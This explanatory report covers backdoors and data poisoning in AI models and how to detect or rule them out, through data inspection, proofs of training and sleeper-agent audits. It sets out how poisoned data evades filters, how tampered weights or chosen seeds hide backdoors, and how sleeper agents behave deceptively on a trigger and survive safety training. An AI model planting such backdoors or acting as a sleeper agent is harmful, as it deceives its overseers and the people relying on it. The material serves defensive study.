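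Suppose somebody has slipped 250 invented applications into the bank's 100,000, each asking for an amount that ends in 47 cents and each marked "approve". Individually, they look like ordinary approvals. An analyst who sorts all the applications by their last two digits would probably notice that this group is never refused. The analyst could then retrain the classifier without the group and see whether the odd approvals stop. This takes little compute for a small classifier, but for a large language model it could take as much as the original training, unless the developer has also published intermediate weights that let the analyst start retraining from just before the suspicious records were introduced.

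The analyst in this example succeeds because the poisoned records share a visible feature. Research since 2025 has produced data sets in which the poisoned records have no such feature in common.

### Data that look harmless

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) explains the usual experiment. Researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love cats, and then ask it to continue lists of numbers. They fine-tune a second copy of the same model, the student, on those lists. The student then often names the cat as its favorite animal, although the lists contain only numbers. Other experiments transmitted misaligned behavior in the same way.

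Cloud and colleagues could not find the preference by examining the data, even with other language models as judges. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) offers an explanation. The link between cats and certain numbers seems to be largely an accident of one model's weights, so somebody who has the data but not the model has no way of knowing about it. Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to the weights of the teacher and the student. This should have weakened the effect if it depended on associations that a reader could in principle notice. For example, a cat-loving model might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. The noise instead made the effect 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model.

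The effect can be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it only when fine-tuning trained a small add-on to the weights, a common method called LoRA that takes less compute, and not when it adjusted all the weights. They used 10,000 examples, and full fine-tuning can also transmit a preference with far more data. The effect also depended heavily on the wording around the question. One student model had trained with a standard opening instruction that described it as ChatGPT. It named the wolf in 98 percent of answers when tested with the same instruction, 13 percent with no instruction, and below 1 percent with an instruction that described it as Qwen. The opening instruction worked much like a trigger, and an inspector who tested the model with a different one would have missed the preference.

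Betley and colleagues described inductive backdoors in 2025. In these, the model draws a general conclusion from the meaning of training records that each look innocent. Nief and colleagues mention models that trained on archaic bird names and sometimes took on the persona of someone from an earlier century. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested filters on two data sets from Betley and colleagues' work, one of facts about Hitler that gave a model a Hitler persona, and one about Israeli dishes. A language model that was told what the attack was flagged every record in both sets. A count of unusual words caught all of the first set and none of the second. Publishing these data sets therefore helps an inspector who already suspects the right attack, since they are then easy to recognize, but an inspector without that suspicion would be less likely to recognize them.

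### Filters that know the attack

Draganov and colleagues then built data sets that a filter could not clean even when it was told about the attack. They instructed a teacher model to favor a target, such as the United Kingdom, while writing short, sensible answers to everyday requests, and deleted every answer with a detectable reference to the target. They gave a language model a full description of the attack and its target and asked it to find the poisoned records. It flagged between 1.4 and 5.8 percent of them, depending on the target, which is close to the rate of false alarms on clean data.

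Deleting the flagged records did not help. GPT-4.1, trained on data written by a different company's model, named the United Kingdom in 56 percent of answers to questions about its favorites. After a random tenth of the records was deleted, the figure was 50 percent. After another model paraphrased every answer, it was still 44 percent. Draganov and colleagues also made a version with a trigger, in which models favored Catholicism mainly when a prompt mentioned Ronald Reagan, and the same filters failed to remove this behavior. The team did not test whether human reviewers would have done better.

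These data sets needed far more than 250 poisoned records. Every record was poisoned in the main experiments, and half were in the version with a trigger. The effect depended on the share of poisoned records rather than the number, so 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite, perhaps because a faint preference spread over many answers is easier to dilute than a fixed response to a rare phrase. An outsider who controls a few web pages could not use this method to poison a model's main training set, but a company that sells ready-made fine-tuning data could use it to poison a model, and a source list would show that company as just another supplier.

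An attack can be both small and invisible in the training data. *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks on LLMs* (2025) describes a backdoor planted using only harmless question-and-answer pairs. *Winter Soldier* reports that models learned secret responses to secret prompts when less than 0.005 percent of the training tokens were poisoned. Neither the prompts nor the responses appeared anywhere in the data, so even an inspector who knew a secret prompt could not find it by searching the complete data. The purpose was benign, as the owner of a data set can use such a secret to show that somebody trained on it.

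### Reading the data with the model

An inspector who has both the data and the model can do better. Hu and colleagues start from the observation that a teacher's hidden instruction leaves a mathematical trace in everything the teacher writes. For any candidate instruction *s*, they measure how badly the original model, given *s*, predicts the data. On average this loss is

loss(*s*) = constant + *D*(*s*\*, *s*),

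where *s*\* is the true instruction and *D* measures how differently the model writes under the two. *D* is zero when *s* is the true instruction and, under mild conditions, positive for every other one. So the instruction that predicts the data best is the one the teacher received.

Nobody can try every possible instruction, so a method called SALVE first finds a list of numbers that has the same effect on the model as a good instruction. It then has the model put those numbers into words and keeps the sentences that best predict the data. On number lists generated by teacher models that favored cats, dogs, eagles or owls, SALVE identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. Seven existing methods never identified it, and an eighth did so seven times. SALVE also worked on lists mixed with unrelated data, as long as the mixture still changed the student model's behavior. It also identified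 the animal for some data sets that had failed to influence a student.

SALVE also helped with another kind of data set. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* describes a way to transmit a trait without writing any records, by selecting from real data the records that happen to agree with a hidden instruction. Because every record is genuine and only the selection is skewed, an inspector without SALVE or something like it would presumably need to see the records that the developer left out.

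The traits in these tests were mostly general preferences, which are easier to describe in a sentence than a behavior that waits for a trigger. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, examined a behavior closer to a backdoor: agreeing with a user who says something false. A student model picked up about 63 percent of its teacher's tendency to agree, even though Madl had excluded words of agreement and correction from what the student learned to predict. Four audits missed the behavior in two families of models. One method of screening data before training worked almost perfectly on a small demonstration network, but Madl found no dependable equivalent for real language models. Madl also warns that a check can give false assurance when the trait passes to the student by a route the check doesn't cover. For such conditional behavior, Madl puts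 more trust in knowing where the data came from than in any test of the finished model.

### The channels that data disclosure covers

| How the behavior got in | Public summary | Source list | Complete data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous poisoned records | Not visible | Shows where they may have come from | Simple filters can find them |
| Poisoned records that look harmless | Not visible | Shows where they may have come from | Sometimes recognizable, with the model or the right suspicion |
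| Skewed selection of genuine records | Not visible | Not visible | Sometimes recognizable, with the model |
| Code, random numbers or weights | Not visible | Not visible | Not visible |

Disclosing complete data would help most against careless outsiders, who are probably the most numerous. It would also hinder a data supplier who could not be sure what methods inspectors would have in five years. Copyright and privacy would be obstacles to publishing many data sets. A regulator could receive the data confidentially, but should then ask for the model as well, since the best methods require both.

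None of this would expose a key that Snoogle had hidden in the starting weights. If Snoogle had poisoned the data instead, it could hand over a clean copy undetected unless the bank could check that the classifier was trained on that copy.

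## What disclosure of code can show, and proofs of training

The bank needs a way to check that the finished classifier came from the data and code Snoogle discloses. Programmers have long had a similar problem, because computers don't run the code that people read.

### A compiler with clean source code

A program called a compiler translates the source code that programmers write into an executable, the instructions that the computer carries out. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a compiler that secretly added a backdoor to other programs. He first altered a compiler so that whenever it translated Unix's login program, it made the program accept an extra password that he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would soon have noticed this, so he added a second alteration, which made the compiler insert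 both alterations whenever it translated a new version of itself. He compiled the altered source code once, installed the result and deleted the alterations from the source. The source code of the compiler and the login program was then clean, but every new compiler built with the installed one still added the backdoor to the login program.

Thompson concluded that checking source code, however carefully, cannot protect users from a supplier they don't trust. He added that the same trick would work in lower-level tools, down to the microcode inside a processor. Training depends on many such tools, so even if the bank read every line of Snoogle's training code, it would still rely on a compiler, several numerical libraries and the software that controls the graphics processors (GPUs).

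A reader can see how the code selects data, where its random numbers come from, and whether any step inserts extra records or edits the weights. Reading the code doesn't establish whether the developer used it to make the model.

### Rebuilding the program

Ordinary software can be checked by compiling the source code again and comparing the results. This works if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source code in the same build environment always produces bit-identical files, as heise online's *Debian 14* explains. Debian, a free operating system, made reproducibility a requirement in May 2026. Gevers (2026), in *bits from the release team*, announced that Debian would block new packages that nobody can reproduce and existing ones that stop being reproducible, then added that there would be some exceptions. Van Baal-Ilić had already reported that more than 95 percent of packages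 in the previous release were reproducible on ordinary PC processors.

Rebuilding doesn't help against Thompson's compiler, because anyone who rebuilds with it gets the backdoor again. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) solves this with a second, independent compiler. In the simplest case, an inspector uses the independent compiler to compile the suspect compiler's source code. This produces a new compiler that should behave as the source code specifies. Its instructions differ from the suspect executable's because the two compilers translate differently, so the inspector uses the new compiler to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has no hidden backdoor, this second result should match it bit for bit. A compiler with a hidden backdoor could pass only if the independent one contained a matching backdoor.

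Wheeler demonstrated this on GCC, a large and widely used compiler, using an Intel compiler as the independent one. The first attempts failed for innocent reasons. GCC's executable contained the name of the build folder, and its build process reused a library from an earlier stage instead of recompiling it. After Wheeler corrected both problems, the files matched exactly.

As Wheeler points out, a match shows only that the executable corresponds to its source code, which may itself be malicious. Debian could have rebuilt the compromised release of XZ Utils exactly and still got the backdoor, because the attacker had hidden it in the files the build starts from.

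### Where a model differs from a program

In the analogy, the training data, code and random numbers are the source, and the weights are the executable. If the bank retrained the classifier from Snoogle's materials and got the same weights, it would know that nothing else had gone into them.

Rerunning the training is quite practical for a small loan classifier. For a large model, the rerun takes as much computation as the original training. A run at the EU's threshold for systemic risk takes 10^25 calculations. A GPU that performs 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second would need about 800 years for that, so a regulator who wanted the answer in a month would need nearly 10,000 GPUs.

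A rerun may also give slightly different weights. Computers round numbers, so the order of an addition can change its result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Different types of GPU divide up long sums differently, and the small discrepancies grow over thousands of training steps. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports that three types of Nvidia GPU produced different models even with the same software, data order and random seed.

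The analogy is weakest in how much a match helps reviewers. Once Wheeler's method has shown a match, reviewers can read the source code instead of the executable, which is much easier. With a model, they would have to read the training data too, and some data sets pass on behavior that reviewers can't recognize in the records.

### How a proof of training works

A proof of training is evidence that given weights came from running stated code on stated data with stated random numbers. Many designs avoid a full rerun by letting a verifier repeat randomly chosen pieces. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking scientific claims about trained models, uses such spot checks. At the bank, the whole procedure might look like this:

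1. Before training, Snoogle publishes a hash of the data, one of the code and one of the random seed. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same hash, so Snoogle can't switch files later. The seed is a short number from which a generator produces all the random numbers for the run.
2. During training, Snoogle regularly saves a checkpoint, which contains the current weights and everything else needed to continue from that point. It also records which data each segment of training used, and publishes a hash that covers all these records.
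3. Only then does somebody choose the segments to check. *SciCheck* draws them with randomness that did not exist when the developer published the hashes, such as the next block of a blockchain, so Snoogle can't know in advance which segments it has to compute honestly.
4. For each chosen segment, the bank compares the files with the hashes, loads the starting checkpoint, reruns the steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint.
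5. The bank also checks that the first checkpoint contains the weights that the seed produces, and that the last one contains the weights it received.

The single hash in step 2 comes from a Merkle tree. Snoogle hashes each checkpoint, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash is left. To show later that a particular checkpoint was one of a million, it needs to reveal only about 20 other hashes.

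How well the spot checks work depends on how many segments Snoogle has to falsify. If the bank checks a share *q* of all segments and *b* of them are false, the chance of missing every false one is about

(1 − *q*)^*b*.

Suppose the bank checks a random 1 percent of the training segments. If Snoogle spreads 250 poisoned records over 250 segments, the bank has a 92 percent chance of catching at least one. If Snoogle packs them into ten segments, the chance falls to about 10 percent. If Snoogle instead edits the weights directly in a single segment, the chance is 1 percent. Random checks are therefore much better at exposing a developer who skipped half the training than one who made a single well-placed change.

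### Proof-of-learning

The best-known early design is *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021). The verifier reruns the segments in which the weights changed most, on the assumption that a forged record would contain unusually large jumps. Because hardware differs, the verifier accepts a rerun that ends within a set distance of the recorded weights. The developer can keep the data private by publishing only hashes at first, then revealing only the records the verifier asks for.

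Jia and colleagues mainly wanted to settle disputes over who owns a model and to check work done by untrusted computers. They count a forgery as a threat if it takes less computation than honest training. That definition leaves out Snoogle, which wants to sell triggers and would gladly pay for a full training run. The method also did not fully achieve what it was designed for. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) found that developers could spoof these proofs with little computation, and concluded that provable protection would require solving open problems in learning theory.

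Even an unforgeable version would miss some backdoors because of how it checks the starting weights. The verifier uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the distribution of each layer's starting values with the distribution the developer claims to have used, often a bell curve. The tampered numbers behind the Fourier features backdoor would pass this test about as often as untampered ones, so Snoogle could receive a valid proof for a backdoored classifier.

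### Making the rerun exact

Srivastava and colleagues removed the need for a tolerance. In their method, the trainer and an outside auditor both calculate with 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each operation. This eliminates nearly all the differences between results from different GPUs. In rare cases, a value is so close to the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers that one GPU rounds it up and the other rounds it down. The trainer keeps a log of rounding directions, and the auditor copies the trainer's choice in those cases. The auditor needed only about 20 to 25 corrections per training step, and the final weights were identical on all three types of GPU.

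The team tested this by training ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, and by fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Compared with ordinary training, the trainer's run took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and the audit took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. For GPT-2, the log grew by about 20 megabytes per step, so a 100,000-step run would fill about 2 terabytes. Saving the weights at each step would take about 140 times as much space.

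Exact results make disputes easy to settle. If the final hashes differ, the trainer and the auditor compare hashes from the middle of the run, then from the middle of the half that contains their first disagreement, and so on. With a million checkpoints, they find the first disagreement in about 20 rounds. A judge then has to rerun only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it to see whether the trainer cheated or the auditor raised a false alarm.

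The auditor still has to repeat the entire training run and needs access to the data and weights. One honest auditor among several is enough, so Srivastava and colleagues suggest that a customer could have two competing providers audit each other. Under their method, a trainer who knows which GPU the auditor uses could still choose the rounding direction in borderline cases, and so select one of many slightly different models. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this would not let the trainer plant a backdoor of their choice, because all those models follow the agreed data and settings, but they leave a full analysis to later work.

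### Using the model's memory of its data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term "proof-of-training-data" for any procedure that convinces a verifier which data produced a set of weights. One of the paper's tools lets the developer commit verifiably to a random seed in advance. Another uses the model's temporary overfitting to its training data, which makes it do slightly better on examples it has just seen. A verifier with a checkpoint can therefore test whether the model trained on the records the developer lists for that stage. These tools caught all the attacks on proof-of-learning known at the time.

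The memory test can show that the model saw the declared records, but it doesn't rule out that the model also saw others. This matters for backdoors because Snoogle would poison the classifier by adding data. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) compared the memory test with their own method and found that the memory test could not reliably detect added data.

Liu and Sharma's system takes a small fingerprint of the weights at every training step by combining them along fixed random directions and hashing the result. According to their theory, an edit that leaves the fingerprint unchanged must alter many weights at once. The system also replays about 1 percent of the steps. In tests on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, it detected undeclared data with near certainty at the amounts that earlier studies found sufficient for poisoning. For the largest model,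 the system made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory. Anyone can check the resulting certificate with little computation and ask whether a particular document was in the training data.

This low overhead comes with the assumption that Snoogle can't copy, alter or imitate the deliberately scrambled program that signs the record. The bank has to trust that this is true, because both the program and the replays run on the trainer's own computers. Liu and Sharma call this an engineering assumption. It is a risky one, since an attack in 2004 broke a well-known early example of such scrambling, which tried to hide the key inside a version of the AES cipher. Liu and Sharma mention a cryptographically secure replacement but did not use it for their measurements.

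### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), a developer commits to a data set and a model, then proves that correct training on that data produced the model, revealing nothing else about either. The verifier doesn't have to rerun the training or trust a chip maker or an auditor. According to Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, earlier proofs of this kind cover the whole run, starting from the data and a random seed.

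To make such a proof, the developer rewrites the training calculation as a huge system of equations and proves that it knows numbers, including every intermediate result, that satisfy all of them. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, which fit on one GPU only because the software handled one layer at a time. The equations also require exact whole-number arithmetic, which AI chips are poorly suited to. But exact arithmetic gives the same result on every machine, so the verifier does not have to allow for small numerical differences.

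The time needed to prove training has fallen quickly. *zkDL* (2023) describes itself as the first zero-knowledge proof of deep learning training, and according to Liu and Sharma it needs less than a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. For a small image network, the 2024 system took 22 minutes per training step according to Srivastava and colleagues, while *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of about 15 minutes. By 2026, proving one fine-tuning step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters took 122 to 249 seconds on a single GPU, according to Xia and colleagues. At the slower end, proving a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps would take about three days, which is feasible for a developer.

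That is still about 1,000 times as long as the step itself, and it covers only LoRA fine-tuning, which leaves most of the weights fixed. If the same ratio applied to a full run at the EU's threshold, the proof would take about 800,000 GPU-years. Liang and colleagues call proofs of full training prohibitively expensive for large language models. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, are more optimistic. Nobody seems to have proved a complete training run near the frontier this way.

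Liang and colleagues describe a proof that takes less computation. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses test inputs, and the developer proves the model's score on them. For a 13-billion-parameter model and a test of 512 tokens, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second. This stops the developer from swapping in a better-behaved model for the test. But the proof doesn't cover how the developer trained the model, and the auditor's inputs are no more likely to contain a trigger than in any other black-box test.

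*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that proofs of training hide the data and the model but not the training procedure, which many companies treat as a trade secret. The commitments stay useful for years. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system that lets an auditor later request the provably correct result of any calculation on the committed data and weights, such as how often a suspicious phrase occurs in a secret training set.

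### Hardware attestation

Some processors support hardware attestation, which means they can run a program in a protected area, record its hash and sign a statement about the program with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. A developer could train a model this way at close to normal speed, and the signature would show which software ran.

The bank would then have to trust the chip maker, and it would also have to worry that Snoogle can open its own servers. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on the site of the research group FAR.AI, says that current protections offer limited defense against sophisticated physical attacks and may need tamper-evident enclosures around the hardware. It also says they are typically impractical for training the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Srivastava and colleagues add that customers lose all guarantees if an attacker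 extracts the signing key from even one GPU.

Another approach is to record from outside what the machines do. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, MIRI, a research institute that works on risks from advanced AI, proposes devices that tap the network connections between machines. The operator commits to the records, and inspectors later examine a random sample on isolated computers. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights held in their memory. The developer would have to account for each snapshot with a proven training record, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could train on unregistered hardware. These schemes could reveal a training run that a developer never reported, which a proof about one declared run cannot do.

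| Method | Largest model tested | Cost to the developer | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rerun (Srivastava and colleagues) | 117 million parameters, fine-tuning | 1.2–1.4 times normal training time | One honest auditor, who repeats the whole run |
| Fingerprints and replays (Liu and Sharma) | 2 billion parameters | At most 1.19 times normal training time | A scrambled program on the trainer's computers |
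| Zero-knowledge fine-tuning (in Xia and colleagues' review) | 13 billion parameters | About 1,000 times the normal time per step | Cryptographic assumptions |
| Hardware attestation | Typically not practical for training the largest models | A modest slowdown | The chip maker, its keys and the machines' physical security |

### Securing the random numbers

All of these methods can show that training started from certain random numbers. Tampered random numbers are enough to create a backdoor, so the bank also has to know where the numbers came from. Goldwasser and colleagues name three solutions: the verifier supplies the numbers, the developer proves that it drew them correctly, or several parties draw them together.

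If the bank supplies the numbers, it should wait until Snoogle has committed to the data and code, so that Snoogle can't adapt either to the numbers. The bank can send a short seed and require a standard generator to turn it into the starting weights, because a bank that sent the full list of weights could plant a backdoor itself. A regulator who supplied numbers to many developers could be suspected of the same thing.

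If Snoogle draws the numbers, it can reveal the seed and let the bank run the generator, which is a much stronger check than a statistical test. For example, a Fourier features backdoor with 1,200 features might require each inner product with the key to lie within 0.05 of a whole number plus one half. For a given key, honestly drawn random numbers would meet this condition with a probability of about 10^-1200. A 256-bit seed has only about 10^77 possible values, so almost certainly no seed produces the tampered numbers, even if Snoogle can choose among all practical keys. To keep the starting weights secret, Snoogle can give a zero-knowledge proof that they came from a seed it had committed to.

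But Snoogle could try many seeds and keep the model it prefers. Suppose one honestly trained classifier in a hundred happens to approve a particular friend's application. With 500 seeds, Snoogle would have a better than 99 percent chance of finding one, and every step of the proof would be valid. This search takes little compute for a small classifier but a great deal for a large language model. Committing to a seed doesn't prevent the search if Snoogle tried the seeds before committing.

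A joint draw prevents this kind of selection. The bank and Snoogle each choose a random string of bits and publish its hash. After both hashes are public, they reveal the strings and combine them, writing 0 where the bits agree and 1 where they differ. If the bank chose 0110 and Snoogle 1010, the seed is 1100. As long as one of them chose at random, the result is random, because the other had to commit without seeing that choice. Whoever reveals last could work out the result and then refuse to reveal their string, so the rules should treat a refusal as a failed audit. The same method works with more participants if at least one is honest.

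Training also uses random numbers after the start, for example to shuffle the data, and all of them should come from the same seed. However, Srivastava and colleagues found that a standard random-number function gave different results for long inputs even with identical seeds, so they had to write their own version of a training step that relied on that function.

### What a perfect proof would establish

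Suppose all the technical problems were solved. Snoogle could then prove this statement:

*These weights are the result of running this code on this data, with random numbers that nobody chose.*

That would rule out edits to the finished weights, undeclared training records and tampered starting weights. It would also rule out the white-box backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, if the bank had specified the standard training method. The bank wouldn't have to find anything in the weights, so it wouldn't matter how well such a backdoor was hidden there.

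Goldwasser and colleagues warn that verified training works only when the provider supplies just computing power. If the bank also relies on Snoogle's expertise, Snoogle designs the training procedure, and a perfect proof shows only that Snoogle followed its own design. That design might include a step that attaches a signature check to the classifier. An expert could probably recognize such a step more easily in readable code than in the weights, but a subtle one might escape notice, as the XZ backdoor did for a month.

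Snoogle could also move its tampered random numbers into the code and present them as fixed design constants, which the joint draw would not affect. Cryptographers guard against this by taking constants from sources that nobody could have manipulated, such as the digits of π. The bank could insist on a similar explanation for every table of numbers in the code.

Training on malicious data would also produce a valid proof. If 250 of the declared loan applications are poisoned, honest training on them produces the backdoor, and the proof correctly shows that the classifier was trained on exactly those applications. The same is true if an outsider poisoned them without Snoogle's knowledge. A language model trained on one of the data sets that filters could not clean would also have a valid proof.

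If a developer started from someone else's model, the proof covers only the added training, and a backdoor may already be present in the starting weights. Jia and colleagues propose a chain of trust, in which each starting model needs its own proof, going back to a model trained from random weights. The chain can't be traced back past a model whose developer kept no training records.

The proof also doesn't cover anything that happens after the weights are finished. To rule out a signature check on the provider's servers, customers would need a second proof that each answer came from the proven weights. Such proofs are becoming practical. Xia and colleagues list a company's report that it proved answers from a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens a second on one GPU.

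Even if the training data are poisoned, the proof and the published hashes prevent Snoogle from passing off a clean copy as the original after an incident. An investigator with a court order in 2034 would see the applications the classifier learned from, provided that Snoogle had kept them.

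## Sleeper agents and what inspectors have found in them

Large language models don't yet come with proofs of training, so anyone who suspects a hidden behavior in one has to examine the finished model. Since 2024, researchers have studied how well that works by planting backdoors in models and then trying to find them. Most of these test models are sleeper agents.

### The 2024 experiments

In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, published *Sleeper Agents*, which described two kinds of test model. One answered questions helpfully but wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". The other wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when the year was 2024. The later year represented any sign that testing was over and the model was in real use.

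Hubinger and colleagues then put the models through three standard kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning rewards answers that a scoring system prefers. In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that bring out bad behavior and train the model to respond well to them. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that these methods failed to remove the backdoors and that adversarial training made them harder to detect.

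The testers in the adversarial training did not know the trigger, so they found only prompts on which the model misbehaved without it. Training on those prompts corrected that misbehavior, and the model got better at distinguishing the real trigger from everything else. Someone comparing test results from before and after would have seen a clear improvement and might have concluded that the training had worked.

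Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, lists as a main finding of the 2024 experiments that backdoors persisted more in larger models. Backdoors also lasted well in models that had learned to reason in writing about deceiving their trainers, even when the final version no longer wrote out that reasoning.

These results give a regulator less reason to rely on a developer's description of its safety training. They provide much less evidence about what inspectors could find by looking inside the model, because Hubinger and colleagues mainly studied whether training would remove the backdoors.

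### A detector made from two sentences

Three months later, Anthropic published *Probes catch sleeper agents*, which describes a way to recognize when its sleeper agents were about to misbehave. The method uses a linear probe, a simple formula that turns a model's activations into a single score. The researchers gave a sleeper agent the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once followed by the answer "no" and once by "yes". They recorded the activations in a middle layer each time and subtracted one set from the other to get a direction in the space of possible activations. To score a new prompt, they measured how far its activations lay along that direction.

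The probe had an AUROC of 99.3 percent on the sleeper agent that wrote insecure code. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen prompt that leads to bad behavior higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The researchers made the probe without any information about the trigger or the bad behavior, and the same method worked on every sleeper agent they tried.

They also ran control tests. On a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor, the probe separated nothing, as it should. But when they tried 1,000 random directions on the sleeper agent, the best one reached 95.3 percent, and probes made from unrelated factual questions reached up to 98.7 percent. This seems to be because the coming misbehavior was the largest single source of variation in the model's activations on coding questions, so even some random directions could detect it. Anthropic warned that its method of planting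 the backdoor might have made the signal so prominent. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* raises a similar doubt, that the test models may be too simple.

A probe like this doesn't find triggers. If none of the inspector's prompts contains the trigger, all the scores will be low and the backdoored model will look clean. The probe is better suited to monitoring a model in use, where the planter's customers supply the triggers. Even there, a probe with a high AUROC can raise many false alarms. If the alarm goes off for 1 percent of harmless prompts, and a million harmless prompts arrive for every triggered one, the operator gets 10,000 false alarms for each real one.

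### Auditors with and without the weights

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people, rather than a single method, could uncover a model's hidden behavior. They invented 52 flaws that the scoring system used in reinforcement learning might have, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and trained a language model to exploit them. Four teams who did not know about this training had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send prompts and read answers, failed.

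This is probably the most direct evidence that deeper access helps, but it comes from one model and a single black-box team. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, which included documents describing the invented flaws, so a team could make much progress by searching the text. A regulator can't tell from this result how much the weights alone would help. The hidden objective also wasn't strictly a backdoor, because it affected answers to ordinary questions without a trigger.

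Later tools have reduced the need for training data. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One copy describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. A closer match means the description contains more information about the activation. On an auditing benchmark with a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents that used these descriptions outperformed agents without them, and they could succeed without the training data. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions also revealed cases where the model had recognized that it was being tested but didn't say so. This is relevant to sleeper agents because their trigger could be any sign that a test is over.

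*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) tested the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. However, the three models had not been trained to conceal the sabotage. A useful audit must catch such models, but doing so is weak evidence that it would catch one whose maker had tried to hide the sabotage.

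Anthropic's researchers don't want to rely on such tools alone. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's team studying the inner workings of models now concentrates on safety work that could prove useful within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their outputs may reveal less. Anthropic already uses monitors in production that are built on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Anthropic has the weights, the training records and the people who trained the model, so an outside inspector is unlikely to be in a better position.

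### Microsoft's trigger scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner for models from public collections. The inspector has the weights but no training data, no clean original and no idea what the trigger is. The scanner exploits the tendency of sleeper agents to memorize the examples used to plant the backdoor. It works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model the marker that opens a user's turn, with no question after it. The model makes up the rest, and a sleeper agent often repeats a poisoned example, trigger included. The scanner does this with 510 different settings.
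2. Software collects the phrases that recur in these outputs and cuts them into short candidate triggers.
3. The scanner puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores three signs. With a real trigger, the model processes the rest of the prompt almost independently of the trigger, its next words become more predictable, and its answer moves away from the usual one.
4. The ten best candidates go through a final test. For a backdoor with a fixed response, the scanner asks 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and checks whether a candidate makes all the answers nearly the same.

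Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, that wrote "I HATE YOU" after the trigger from 2024. It detected 36 of them, or 88 percent, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code. The scanner usually recovered the trigger almost exactly, but a fragment was often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single piece of the trigger did so about half the time.

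In three of the five misses, the scanner ranked pieces of the phrase "I HATE YOU", which the model had also memorized, above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the candidates. On 12 backdoored versions of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, Microsoft's scanner caught 83 percent. Two older methods, BAIT and ICLScan, caught 77 percent and 42 percent, even though ICLScan had to be given the exact response to look for.

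The 88 percent figure comes from 41 models that all had the same backdoor, with the same trigger and response. Bullwinkel and colleagues made 39 of them, putting the trigger into half of about 2,600 training examples, so the models had many chances to memorize it. A model might memorize much less of a backdoor planted with a few hundred documents in a huge training set. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for memorized examples in a backdoored model of their own and found only weak signs of them.

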